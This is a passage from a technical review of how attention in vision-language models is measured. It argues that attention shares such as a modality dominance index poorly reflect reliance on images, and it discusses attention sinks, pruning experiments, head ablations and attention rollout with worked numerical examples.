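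The audio and time-series models show the same pattern. In the middle layers of Qwen2-Audio-7B, ten times as many audio tokens raised the MDI about threefold, from 3.24 to 10.10, so the ratio of total text attention to total audio attention must have fallen by more than two thirds. In the middle layers of the time-series model ChatTS-14B, a fivefold repetition raised the MDI from 4.37 to 10.72, so the ratio of total text attention to total time-series attention roughly halved. The paper takes these results as evidence that text keeps its priority even when other tokens are more numerous, but text's share of total attention fell in both models.

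The revised paper acknowledges that the replication test may have confounds. Repetition makes the sequence longer, shifts the positions of later tokens and creates an input unlike the model's training data. Adding the same number of different but uninformative tokens instead would help separate the effect of redundancy from that of length.

### Pruning image and video tokens

The paper proposes removing tokens as a remedy for text dominance. In the 2025 version, the researchers kept only the image patches that received the most attention from a summary token in LLaVA's image encoder. The middle-layer MDI fell from 10.23 to 0.86 after they removed 95% of the patches, which the abstract describes as "well-balanced" and presents as a correction.

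Much of that fall follows from the formula. In the late layers, removing 90% of the patches lowered the MDI from 17.37 to 1.84. If the image's total share of attention had stayed the same, the MDI would have fallen to 1.74, so the image as a whole gained no attention and may have lost a little. Solving the two definitions together gives text about 80% of the attention both before and after pruning. This estimate is rough because both indices are averages, but it shows how the MDI can be near 1 even when total attention is divided very unequally.

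The revision adds a much better test by comparing informed pruning with random pruning. On MMMU-Pro, the two methods left LLaVA with almost the same MDI (3.46 and 3.49), but accuracy was 33.70% with informed pruning and 30.29% with random pruning. The content of the remaining patches therefore affected accuracy but barely changed the MDI.

The size of the difference is less certain. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) built the benchmark from college-level questions after filtering out many that language models could answer without the picture. Random guessing scores 24.9% with four options and 12.8% with ten. LLaVA's scores appear to come from the four-option version, since a somewhat newer model of the same size and family scored 33.7% with four options and 19.4% with ten. If so, even informed pruning leaves the model less than 9 points above chance. On the benchmark's 1,730 questions,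 a gap of 3.4 points is only slightly larger than the sampling error of an unpaired comparison. The random scores are averages over three draws, and the paper gives no error bars.

Two further tests support the same conclusion. On 500 questions from MMBench-EN, a general test of image understanding, LLaVA scored 73.4% with all its image tokens. With 75% of them removed, it scored 73.6% under informed pruning and 70.6% under random pruning. With 90% removed by informed pruning, it still scored 72.6%. Accuracy hardly changed, though removing this many tokens should have improved it if a high MDI were holding the model back.

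The clearest comparison uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 video questions from MVBench. Informed selection kept the half of the video tokens that received the most attention at an intermediate layer, and random selection kept the same number:

| Video tokens | Late-layer MDI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 523.83 | 61% |
| Half, informed selection | 271.68 | 64% |
| Half, random selection | 313.70 | 58% |

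If the attention shares stayed constant, halving the tokens would halve the MDI to 262. Informed and random selection both come fairly close to that. The paper points out that informed selection gave a lower MDI than the full video and raised accuracy by three points. But random selection also cut the MDI, by 40%, and it lowered accuracy by three points. Choosing useful tokens, or discarding distracting ones, explains the results better than rebalancing attention does.

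The informed method also shows that attention weights can be useful without measuring a modality's contribution. The weights ranked tokens within the video well enough to beat a random choice, which is a different task from measuring how much the whole video mattered compared with the text.

### When removing the image hurts most

The bucket experiment in *When Language Overrules* comes closest to testing reliance directly. The researchers grouped examples by MDI and measured how much performance fell without the image. The drop was largest in the buckets where attention favoured text most.

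The loss of performance without the image shows that the model was using the image in the high-MDI buckets, however little attention each patch received. If a high MDI meant that the model was answering mainly from the text, removing the image should have made little difference. The researchers interpret the result as under-attention, meaning that the model gives too little attention to images on the questions that need them. Another possibility is that the MDI doesn't measure reliance at all.

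These interpretations are partly compatible, since a model can use an image and still not use it enough. But the under-attention reading includes the further claim that more attention to the image would improve the answers, and removing the image can't test that. The experiment is good evidence against using the MDI to judge reliance, but weak evidence that the model needs to attend more to images.

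Question length could also produce the pattern. In a model with 576 image tokens, if text and image receive equal shares of attention, a question of 25 tokens has an MDI of 23, while one of 100 tokens has an MDI of 5.8. Short questions such as "What is this?" also contain fewer clues, so they may depend more on the picture. Sorting by MDI would then partly sort by question length. Comparing questions of the same length would remove this explanation. The buckets' MDIs also reach only 15.6, below the late-layer average reported elsewhere in the paper, so they seem to come from other layers or a different sample.

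In their statement of limitations, the researchers acknowledge that attention-based measures are not causal, that their comparisons between models are observational, and that their compression experiments are limited in scope. These caveats fit the evidence better than the abstract's assertion that models depend heavily on text.

Other studies also suggest that attention shares are a poor measure of reliance. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (2026) compares the image's attention share with an estimate of how the information taken from the image affects the model's decision. In the middle layers, the share was nearly flat while the estimated effect varied. The paper attributes this mismatch to the share ignoring the value vectors and to the fact that it can rise merely because the raw scores of the text tokens fall. Wang, Hou and colleagues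 (2026), in *Compose and Fuse*, likewise found that attention patterns did not encode which of the supplied facts were useful for an answer.

Low attention to image tokens might also mean that they need less processing. Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process then Retrieve* that an image has already been processed by its own encoder when it reaches the language model, whereas the language model must build up the meaning of the text. In the small model PaliGemma-3B, they replaced the image vectors in the last three layers with those from layers 2 to 4. The model's output hardly changed, with an average divergence of 0.20, compared with 34.23 when they did the same to the text. This fits their explanation, but the late layers may also have stopped using the image positions. Most of the experiments used only 100 to 200 images.

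There is also some support for under-attention. *MaLoRA* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025), written by a group that includes three of the researchers behind the MDI, proposes a cause other than redundant tokens. It found that image and text keys form separate clusters. In an early layer of LLaVA, the distance between their distributions was about 0.94, compared with 0.02 or less between random halves of the same modality. The paper argues that queries match text keys better because training on text has largely shaped the queries. Separate clusters don't prove this, since a query could match either one. Fine-tuning that brought the clusters together gave the best or joint-best score in all 42 combinations of model and benchmark, but it also added separate trainable parameters for each modality, which could account for some of the gain.

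The most direct test of under-attention is to increase attention to the image and see whether the answers improve. *EgoArgus* (2026) did this with Qwen3.5-2B by adding a constant to the raw scores of all image tokens. The results were brittle. On questions that need both image and dialogue, accuracy ranged from 36.8% to 68.2% across the conditions tested, and the best result was less than a percentage point above the next. Extra attention to the image can also lower accuracy when the answer is in the dialogue. A targeted boost might work better than a uniform one, particularly on the high-MDI questions in the bucket experiment. If accuracy rose there but not on other questions of the same length, the case for under-attention would be much stronger.

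## Image tokens that receive attention but add little

An attention share counts every unit of attention equally. In many vision-language models, a few image patches receive much of the attention paid to the image, regardless of the question, but pass on very little information. These attention sinks can make the image look more important than it is. There is usually a larger sink at the start of the text, which inflates the text's share in the same way.

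Researchers first observed attention sinks in text-only language models. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao et al., 2023) described tokens, often the first in the sequence, that attract a great deal of attention despite having little meaning. Xiao and colleagues attributed this to the softmax, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) recounts. A head's weights must sum to 1, so it must assign weight to some tokens even when none of them are useful to it. The first token is always available because every later token can attend to it.

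### Extreme values in fixed dimensions

*See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found similar tokens among the image patches of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The same irrelevant patches received high attention whether the current word was "knife" or "cup", so the cause seemed to lie in the patches, not the words. Each patch's vector has 4,096 values, and in these patches the values in dimensions 1415 and 2533 were extremely large. The same two dimensions also have extreme values in the start-of-sequence token, both in LLaVA and in Llama 2, the language model it descends from.

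Kang and colleagues turned this into a test:

φ(x) = max( |x[1415]|, |x[2533]| ) ÷ √( average of x[d]² over all dimensions d )

An image token counts as a sink in a layer if φ is at least 20 for the vector entering that layer. In a vector with 4,096 dimensions, a single value then makes up at least 400/4,096, or about 10%, of the squared length. The dimensions where these large values occur depend on the language model. In Qwen2-VL-7B, they are 458 and 2570. In 100 test questions, the image tokens with high attention fell into two clear groups, one with low φ and one with high φ.

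In one set of labelled photographs, 90.5% of sinks were in the background, compared with 82.9% of all image tokens. Because most image tokens are in the background anyway, a sink's position is only weak evidence that it is irrelevant. Removing the sinks is a better test.

### Removing sinks and measuring what they add

Kang and colleagues blocked the text tokens from attending to the visual sinks in LLaVA. Performance barely changed on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image. Blocking the same number of random image tokens caused a significant drop. The researchers acknowledge that forcing weights to zero puts the model in an unfamiliar state, and that drawing new random tokens in every layer makes the control less consistent than the sink test.

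Two later papers ran further tests on the same model. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) removed tokens before they entered the language model and averaged the scores from four groups of benchmarks. Besides sinks, it removed "dead" tokens, which make up about 30% of the image tokens, barely differ between images and receive little attention. *VisiPruner* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) masked the image tokens with the most or least attention and measured accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about photographs.

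| Change to LLaVA-1.5-7B | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove sinks that form in the language model | 52.7 | 52.7 |
| Remove dead tokens | 52.7 | 53.7 |
| Remove as many other image tokens at random | 52.7 | 50.1 |
| Mask the most-attended 10%, layers 1–2 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Mask the most-attended 10%, layers 9–15 | 61.95 | 54.09 |
| Mask the least-attended 10%, layers 9–15 | 61.95 | 61.93 |

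The first row supports the claim that the model can do without visual sinks. The third row makes the random control of Kang and colleagues harder to explain, because removing roughly 170 random tokens reduced performance by only 2.6 points, while masking a few in their control caused a significant drop. The tests used different benchmarks, and drawing new tokens in each layer may also have affected the result. The last three rows show that high attention does not always indicate a sink, since the most-attended patches in the middle layers carry information that the model needs.

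Kang and colleagues also measured how much the sinks add to the text tokens' vectors. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector after the head's output matrix had transformed it. By this measure, sinks added much less than other image tokens, even though the sinks had larger attention weights.

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) covers four newer models. At the layer where each model's sinks are strongest, the sinks held 29 to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3 to 16% of the length of the attention output vector.

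### Excluding sinks or weighting by length

One correction is to leave the sinks out before computing the image's share. The result depends heavily on whether the text sink is left out too. Suppose a head distributes its attention like this:

| Tokens | Attention |
|---|---|
| Text sink | 0.70 |
| Other text | 0.10 |
| Image sinks | 0.12 |
| Other image tokens | 0.08 |

The raw image share is 0.20. Leaving out only the image sinks lowers it to 0.08/0.88 = 0.09, while leaving out both image and text sinks raises it to 0.08/0.18 = 0.44. Correcting for image sinks alone would therefore make text look even more dominant.

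Excluding sinks also requires a reliable way to find them. Zhang and colleagues compared six detectors in ten models from four families. They defined a visual sink as an image token that lies outside the object in question and receives at least 100 times the average attention for the image's tokens. Detectors that used the length of the hidden state or the value vector worked in some families and did worse than chance in others. The best detector subtracts the average image key, then checks whether a token's key points in the same direction as the text sink's key. In all seven models with substantial visual sinks, it separated the sinks from other image tokens with an AUC of at least 99%.

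The second correction multiplies each token's attention weight by the length of its transformed value vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues did in BERT. This requires no cut-off, because a sink's short value vector lowers its score. *VisiPruner* offers some evidence that the method finds useful image tokens. Fan and colleagues set each token's attention weight to zero in turn, left the other weights unchanged and measured how far the attention output moved, which is the length of the vector that the token had added to the output.

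They used it and a check on the output's direction to reduce 576 image tokens to about 10 in the middle layers. On MM-Vet, which asks for longer answers about images, the model scored 31.9 with the tokens selected this way and 25.4 with the ten that the last text token attended to most. On GQA, the difference was only one point.

### Counting direction as well

Length alone can't show whether two tokens reinforce or oppose each other. The contribution weights of Cunningham and Cirone also count direction, by measuring how much of each weighted vector points along the head's output. Here is a head with one image patch and one word, using vectors of only two numbers:

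| Token | Attention weight | Transformed value vector | Weighted vector | Length | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image patch | 0.8 | (−0.25, 0.25) | (−0.2, 0.2) | 0.28 | −0.2 |
| Word | 0.2 | (3, 0) | (0.6, 0) | 0.60 | 1.2 |

The output is the sum of the weighted vectors, (0.4, 0.2), whose squared length is 0.2. The patch's contribution is the dot product of its weighted vector with the output, divided by that squared length: (0.4 × −0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2) ÷ 0.2 = −0.2. The patch ranks first by attention, with 80%, but second by weighted length, with 32% of the total, and second by contribution, with −20%.

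A patch with a negative contribution still affects the output. Removing the patch while keeping the word's weight at 0.2 would make the output about a third longer and change its direction. Adding up contributions over a modality can hide such effects. Two patches that contribute +0.6 and −0.5 give the image a total of only 0.1, although each changes the output considerably. Taking absolute values avoids this cancellation, but the scores no longer sum to 1.

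In Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Cirone found that the first token received 70.8% of the attention on average. Its share fell to 15.9% after weighting by length and to 14.2% when direction counted too. The drop from counting direction is less certain than the drop from weighting by length, because in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model counting direction raised the share from 14.7% to 24.3%. The paper's figures for the 3-billion and 8-billion models are also identical on all three measures, which suggests a copying error.

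Direction matters more for the other tokens. In the 8-billion-parameter model, attention alone explained 45% of the variance in their contributions. Attention times length explained 58%, and attention times direction explained 83%. These are text-only models, so the percentages may not apply to image patches.

### Where the attention goes when sinks disappear

In one example from *VisiPruner*, Fan and colleagues removed the visual sinks before LLaVA's first layer and examined attention in the third. The visual sinks had held 0.0534 of the attention there. After the removal, the text sinks' attention rose by 0.0505, almost 95% of that amount.

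The softmax alone could produce this result. If the remaining tokens' raw scores stay the same, each token's weight grows in proportion to its previous size. A text sink that already had 90% of the attention would receive about 95% of the freed attention. A starting share of 90% is plausible, given how much of LLaVA's attention goes to the system prompt.

Even this small shift can change a text-versus-image score considerably. If the image's share was 0.12 before the removal, including the 0.0534 on its sinks, it would be at most 0.07 afterwards. The ratio of text to image attention would rise from 7.3 to at least 13, and the MDI would rise almost as steeply, although the model had lost only tokens that it hardly used.

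Zhang and colleagues show a larger shift in the four models above. They kept the image sinks but edited their keys to no longer resemble the text sink's key. The text sink's share of attention rose by 0.10 to 0.21, while accuracy changed by at most three points. The most-attended image token was never on the object in question before the edit, but afterwards it was in 16 to 72% of images, depending on the model. The object gained no attention but moved up the ranking because the image sinks fell below it. This is strong evidence that attention shares can change substantially with little effect on the answers.

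### Redirecting the attention to the image

Kang and colleagues instead moved attention from the sinks to the other image tokens. They first excluded heads with less than 20% of their attention on the image. From the rest, they selected heads where a high fraction of the image attention (at least 0.8 for general questions) fell on tokens other than sinks. In these heads, they took 60% of the attention on all sinks, including text sinks, and divided it among the non-sink image tokens in proportion to their existing weights.

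The method can greatly increase the image's share of attention. Suppose a selected head gives 0.60 to text sinks, 0.10 to other text, 0.05 to image sinks and 0.25 to other image tokens. The method moves 60% of the sinks' combined 0.65, or 0.39, to the other image tokens, which raises the image's total share from 0.30 to 0.66.

LLaVA-1.5-7B improved from 62.0 to 63.5 on GQA and from 50.0 to 53.7 on VizWiz, a set of questions blind people asked about their own photographs. The gain on another general benchmark was only 0.1. The researchers chose their settings on a random 10% of test questions from some of the benchmarks, which may slightly favour the method.

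Kang and colleagues had to choose which heads to change, because when they redirected attention in every head, the model could no longer produce answers and scored zero. Blocking image attention in the selected heads reduced accuracy on POPE more than blocking it in random heads, while blocking it in the unselected heads made little difference. So the fraction of attention outside the sinks helps identify heads that use the image, which the raw image share can't do alone.

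The gains suggest that some heads benefit from more attention to ordinary patches, but the collapse shows that sink attention also serves a purpose. When Zhang and colleagues forced the freed attention onto the image, attention to the object increased by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy did not change. They used newer models and a benchmark of small details in large images, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

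### Where visual sinks come from

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the language model largely determines whether visual sinks form. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B use the same vision encoder but different language models, and visual sinks receive 2% of the attention to image tokens in the first and 24% in the second. In a more direct test on 20 images, removing the text sink's direction from the visual sinks' keys stopped attention from concentrating on those sinks. Copying the text sink's key to eight random image tokens gave those eight 91 to 97% of the attention to image tokens.

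*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* locates the change in the feed-forward part of LLaVA's second layer, after which the visual sinks' vectors point in nearly the same direction as the start token's. But the tokens that will become sinks already resemble one another across images when they enter the language model, so the stages before it probably help determine which patches become sinks.

The layers where sinks appear vary between models. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026), a study of models that process sound and video, finds a text sink by layer 15 but no visual sinks until layer 31. *SAGE* (2026) reports that attention concentrates on the same patches in early and final layers regardless of the prompt, while attention in the middle layers changes with the question. A list of sinks from one layer may therefore be wrong for another.

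Vision encoders also produce sinks, and researchers disagree about them. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, identified encoder sinks by their unusually long vectors. In LLaVA, each received 1.13% of the attention on average, compared with 0.15% for an ordinary image token. The language model did well on questions about the whole scene when it received only these image tokens, and removing them helped it answer questions about details. Luo and colleagues suggest that Kang and colleagues may have mixed the two kinds of sink.

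Fan, Tong and colleagues instead found that the language model largely ignores encoder sinks, and that removing them left the average score at 52.8. Their lower cut-off for vector length may have included tokens that receive less attention. They also found that the average encoder sink had a cosine similarity above 0.99 between images, and took this as evidence that the sinks carry little information specific to any image.

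That inference is too strong, because two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.99 still differ by a vector of length 0.14, which could carry information about the scene. The two experiments' results are also compatible. Encoder sinks may hold enough information to answer some questions but be unnecessary because the other tokens hold the same information.

Gemma-4 is a clearer exception. Most of its layers can attend only to nearby tokens, so the question tokens often can't attend to the text sink, and a few image tokens act as sinks instead. Zhang and colleagues found that these image tokens have value vectors of ordinary size and dominate the attention output of their layers. Excluding them as inert would discard much of the information those layers get from the image.

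### What sinks may do for the model

Sinks can be useful even when they carry little content. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks slow the mixing of information between tokens, which would otherwise make the tokens' vectors too similar in deep models. Cunningham and Cirone propose that sinks can actively cancel the combined effect of many small attention weights. They found that the first token's value vectors tend to point away from those of other tokens, and that shrinking these vectors made Llama-3.1-8B steadily worse at predicting text.

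Image tokens can receive attention even when their content adds little. When Fan, Zhao and colleagues masked all image tokens in the first layer of LLaVA models, the average score fell from 72.6 to 65.2. On GQA, masking them in the first two layers lowered accuracy from 61.95 to 57.41, but moving all their attention weight onto one patch restored it to 61.98. The early layers had to attend to some part of the image, but it hardly mattered which. An ablation that blocks all attention to the image can therefore overstate how much the model relies on what the image shows.

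Some designs add tokens specifically to receive attention. Vision transformers can include "register" tokens, and *One Token Is Enough* (2026) adds a sink token to diffusion language models, which produce text by revising it over several passes. A token that belongs to no modality would be easy to leave out of a modality score. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* offers another solution with gated heads, which its full title describes as "attention-sink-free". A gate can switch off a head directly, although the attention weights don't show when it does.

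### What the corrected scores leave out

Both corrections describe what a token position adds to one layer's attention output, but they can't identify where that information first came from. When Fan, Zhao and colleagues discarded every image token in LLaVA from layer 26 onwards, accuracy on GQA fell only from 61.95 to 61.91. The text tokens already contained the image information needed for the answers. Any corrected score for those layers would count that information as a contribution from the text.

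The scores don't measure the effect on the answer either, because later layers can amplify, ignore or cancel what a token adds.

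## Averaging over heads and layers in vision-language models

Even after correcting for attention sinks, researchers usually average the image's score over heads, layers or both. *The Cost of Language* (Paruchuri, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the average attention to the image across heads tripled, although it did not increase in 12 of the 28 heads and the answer stayed wrong.

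The question came from BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to decide which of four pictures was most likely to be a real photograph. It chose A, but the correct answer was B. Paruchuri and colleagues then ran the model again with most of the detail removed from the text. They had sorted text vectors from 2,000 other images into 256 clusters. In layer 12, they replaced the vector of every token after the image, including the question and the answer options, with the average vector of its nearest cluster. They measured how much attention the position that produces the answer paid to the 1,314 image tokens:

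| Layer | Mean image attention, original text | Mean image attention, replaced text | Heads that rose, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.84% | 4.50% | 14 |
| 20 | 3.86% | 9.43% | 15 |
| 22 | 3.63% | 11.09% | 16 |

In layer 22, the mean over all 28 heads rose by 7.46 percentage points, but only 16 heads increased. Those 16 must have gained at least 13 points on average, and the other 12 did not gain at all, so the mean describes neither group.

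The model still answered A, and its preference for A over B grew. The researchers also doubled each option's original score and subtracted its score with the replaced text, and the combined scores favoured B. Since A led in both runs, B could come out ahead only if replacing the text had more than doubled A's lead.

Paruchuri and colleagues present this single example as an illustration, not as a typical result. The replacement also damaged the question, so there was little reason to expect a better answer. Image attention may have risen only because the replaced text matched the query less well. But the example shows that a large rise in mean image attention can accompany a stronger preference for a wrong answer.

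### Few visual heads or many

Researchers disagree about whether a few specialised heads or many heads carry image information. Attention maps suggest that a small group carries it. *Visual Attention Drifts, but Anchors Hold* calls a head in LLaVA-1.5-7B "visually sensitive" if its attention to the image is more than one standard deviation above the mean for its layer. In the middle layers, these heads focus on the parts of the image relevant to the task.

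The cut-off exaggerates how specialised the selected heads are, though. If the scores in a layer followed a normal distribution, it would select about 16% of the heads, or five out of 32, even if none had a distinct role. The uneven attention map is better evidence of specialisation than the number of heads that pass the cut-off.

*MULTATTNATTRIB* (2026) uses a more demanding test to find the heads that locate evidence in long documents with text and pictures. The researchers replaced the passage or picture that supports an answer with material from another document, then measured how much each head's attention to that position fell. About 80% of the 1,536 heads in Qwen3-VL-30B scored below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and fewer than 2% scored above 0.6.

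The best heads for text and the best heads for images only partly overlapped. The reported overlaps imply that the two lists shared one head in the top four and 11 in the top 20. One of the top text heads was the worst head for images. An average over all heads would hide these differences.

The score measures a change in attention, not in the model's output, so it can't establish that the model needs these heads, even though the paper calls the score causal. The heads are still useful for finding evidence. On questions about images, citations based on the selected heads had an F-score of 0.78, compared with 0.62 when the researchers asked the same model to cite its sources.

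Ablations test whether a model needs particular heads. Shanbhag and colleagues ranked the heads of PaliGemma-3B by their mean attention to the image and suppressed the highest-ranked ones. Another model judged the results:

| Heads suppressed | Accurate captions | Accurate answers to questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 68% |
| 5 | 81% | 72% |
| 10 | 78% | 72% |
| 20 | 66% | 68% |

Shanbhag and colleagues conclude that removing these heads measurably reduces accuracy. The caption results support this, at least for 20 heads, but the answer results don't. The study generally used 100 to 200 images, so a change of four points amounts to only four to eight images. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of heads, since its methods section lists 5, 20 and 50. Suppressing 20 random heads would help show whether the drop in caption performance is specific to heads that attend to the image.

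Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, ran a more systematic test on ten models. They asked each model to name the main object in photographs and kept 200 that it answered correctly. To ablate a head, they replaced the image information available to it with an average, which is less disruptive than setting it to zero. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, ablating one head at a time had little effect. In 80% of cases, no head accounted for more than 5% of the image's effect on the correct word's score.

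The researchers then ablated many heads at once, in different combinations, and fitted a linear model to the results:

predicted score = b + Σ θ(h) · x(h) over all heads h

Here x(h) is 1 if head h is intact and 0 if it is ablated, and the coefficient θ(h) estimates the head's contribution. The score is scaled to be 1 with all heads intact and 0 with all heads ablated. On average, this formula explained more than 77% of the variance in every model, so the combined effect of many heads was fairly predictable even though ablating a single head revealed little.

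### How redundant heads affect an ablation

Redundancy can explain why a head that carries useful information seems unimportant when it is removed alone. Imagine three heads that can each add 0.5 to the score of the correct word, but the score can't exceed 1:

| Heads intact | Score |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 |

Removing any one head has no effect, but removing all three destroys the answer. Fitting the linear model to all eight combinations of heads gives each head a coefficient of 0.375. The model explains 87% of the variance, so a linear model can fit well even when there is much redundancy among the heads.

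Kim and colleagues tested each set of heads for redundancy. They measured how many heads are enough to keep the score above 0.8 when all the others are ablated, and how many must be removed to push the score below 0.2. In the three-head example, these numbers are two and three. In the real models, the second number was much larger than the first, and the gap grew with model size. This is good evidence that many heads can substitute for one another.

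A small group of heads can therefore be sufficient for the model to name an object without being necessary. This could reconcile the attention maps with the ablations, and it might explain why Shanbhag and colleagues could suppress several heads without harming the answers. Another explanation is that ranking heads by attention may pick the wrong ones.

Kim and colleagues found no significant correlation between a head's contribution and its attention to the image. In the LLaVA models, heads in the early layers attended strongly to the image but contributed little, while the important heads were mostly in the middle and later layers. Keeping the score above 0.8 took fewer heads when they were chosen by their coefficients than when they were chosen by attention. Kang and colleagues try to rank heads better with a sink-based selection method.

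Attention was a better guide to which image tokens mattered. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, an image token's attention correlated with its estimated contribution at 0.70, although many tokens with high attention were unnecessary. Averaging over heads may therefore be more reasonable for finding the relevant part of an image than for measuring how much the image mattered.

The relevant heads also depend on the image. Some were important for nearly every photograph, and others for only a few. LLaVA-1.5-7B tended to use similar heads for objects with similar meanings, even when they differed in size and position. The coefficients hardly changed when the researchers reworded the question (average cosine similarity of at least 0.91). These patterns come from one-word answers about a single object, so the model may use heads differently in tasks that require several steps of reasoning.

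### What a late layer attends to

Averaging over layers adds another difficulty, because text tokens take in image information as they pass through the layers. When the answer position attends to a question word in layer 20, that weight counts toward the text share, even if it retrieves information about the image.

Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Language*, measured how much this indirect route matters for video. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B a video and two Italian descriptions that differed in one detail, such as whether a girl walks on a carpet or on a path. The model counted as correct if it assigned a higher probability to the true description. The researchers used attention knockout, which sets the raw scores between chosen tokens to minus infinity so that their attention weights become zero. In one condition, the prompt's text could not attend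 to the video. In another, the response could not. The last two columns show the resulting changes in percentage points:

| Model and type of question | Accuracy with video | Accuracy without video | Prompt text can't attend to video | Response can't attend to video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, spatial | 67% | 54% | −11.75 | −0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, causal | 81% | 62% | −15.50 | +0.25 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, spatial | 68% | 55% | −10.63 | −1.38 |
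| LLaVA-OneVision, causal | 81% | 66% | −12.56 | +0.19 |

Blocking the prompt text removed roughly 80 to 90% of the accuracy gained from the video, while blocking the response had almost no effect. A score based only on the response's attention to video tokens would therefore not reflect most of the video's benefit.

In these four cases, accuracy depended mostly on the two descriptions. Blocking only the instruction to choose between them changed accuracy by less than one point. The results were less clear for questions about the order of events. Both models scored below chance on those even with the video, partly because they were biased towards certain time words.

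Image information takes a different route to the answer when the prompt offers no descriptions to compare. When Kim and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B "What is the main object in the image?", they found that image information went directly to the tokens that mark the start of the model's turn, with no significant amount going to the question. The model kept 97.7% of its score when they used only the most important heads and let only three of these start-of-turn tokens receive image information.

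These findings are compatible if image information moves to the positions where the task requires it. The model has to compare a description with the video, whereas a generic question contains nothing to check. This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also differ in models, inputs and tasks. In both experiments, some positions that hold image information count as text.

In *How Vision Becomes Language*, Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) argue that image evidence generally moves into the question tokens. They studied LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B on six types of question about photographs. In each layer, they averaged the vectors at the image positions and, separately, those at the question positions. They estimated how much information about the answer was available only from the image average, only from the question average, from either one, or only from both together. In the last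 layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, about 82% of this information was available only from the question average and about 6% only from the image average.

To test whether the image was the source of this information, they blocked the question tokens' attention to the image in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6-7B. They predicted increases in the information found only at the image positions, in the information that requires both, and in the total. All three increased for questions about spatial relations, where the total rose by 8.6%, and for logical questions about objects, where it rose by 4.1%. The other four types of question did not show all three increases.

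Wu and colleagues regard the results as causal support for their account. There is reason to doubt this, because the changes are in estimated information, not accuracy, and the estimates are too large to take literally. In one task, the total for LLaVA-1.5-7B was 25.6 bits, which would require at least 50 million possible answers. The researchers describe the method as a proxy.

The second problem is more serious. After the block, the question tokens should contain no image information unless a token between the image and the question passes it on. If most of the information at the question positions had come from the image, the amount there should have fallen sharply, but for one type of question it rose by 9.5%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for the handover. The accuracy losses that Testa and colleagues report are much more convincing.

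Paruchuri and colleagues replaced every image token in Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the average vector of its nearest cluster, at different stages of the model. Accuracy on six BLINK tasks fell by 21 percentage points when they did this just before the language model, but by only 2 points when they did it in layer 16. By then, the model had apparently either used most of the fine detail at the image positions or condensed the necessary information into the clusters. The extra attention to the image in layer 22 in the opening example may therefore have had little detail left to retrieve. The researchers call this test exploratory because the clusters for the different stages came from partly different samples.

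A mean over layers combines attention from before, during and after such changes. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, it also combines different patterns of attention. *Visual Attention Drifts, but Anchors Hold* reports that attention focuses on the relevant regions in the middle layers, then shifts in the late layers back towards regions that some heads attend to in the first layer. Weighting all layers equally would make sense only if attention had the same meaning and effect at every depth.

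### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a method that takes the order of the layers into account. Attention rollout traces attention back through the layers to the input tokens. It starts by averaging the heads in each layer l into a matrix A(l), in which row i contains the weights that token i gives to every token. The residual connection also carries each token's own vector forward, so the method adds the identity matrix I with equal weight. It then multiplies the matrices of all L layers:

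Â(l) = 0.5 · A(l) + 0.5 · I

rollout = Â(L) · Â(L−1) · … · Â(1)

Take a model with two layers and three tokens: an image patch, a question word and the answer position. Each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The invented attention weights are:

| Layer and token being updated | Weight on image | Weight on question | Weight on answer position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, image | 1 | 0 | 0 |
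| Layer 1, question | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Layer 1, answer position | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Layer 2, answer position | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Mixing in the identity matrix turns the last three rows into (0.3, 0.7, 0), (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.4, 0.55), and leaves the first unchanged. The image can reach the final answer vector by three paths. Rollout multiplies the weights along each path and adds the results:

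| Where the image information is after layer 1 | Layer 2 weight × layer 1 weight |
|---|---|
| Image | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 |
| Question | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 |
| Answer position | 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.0275 |
| Total | 0.1975 |

The same calculation gives 0.3075 for the question and 0.495 for the answer position itself. A plain mean of the answer position's attention over the two layers gives 0.10 for the image and 0.45 for the question. The image's share of the combined image and question weight is 18% by the plain mean and 39% by rollout. Most of the difference comes from the path through the question word, which the plain mean counts entirely as text.

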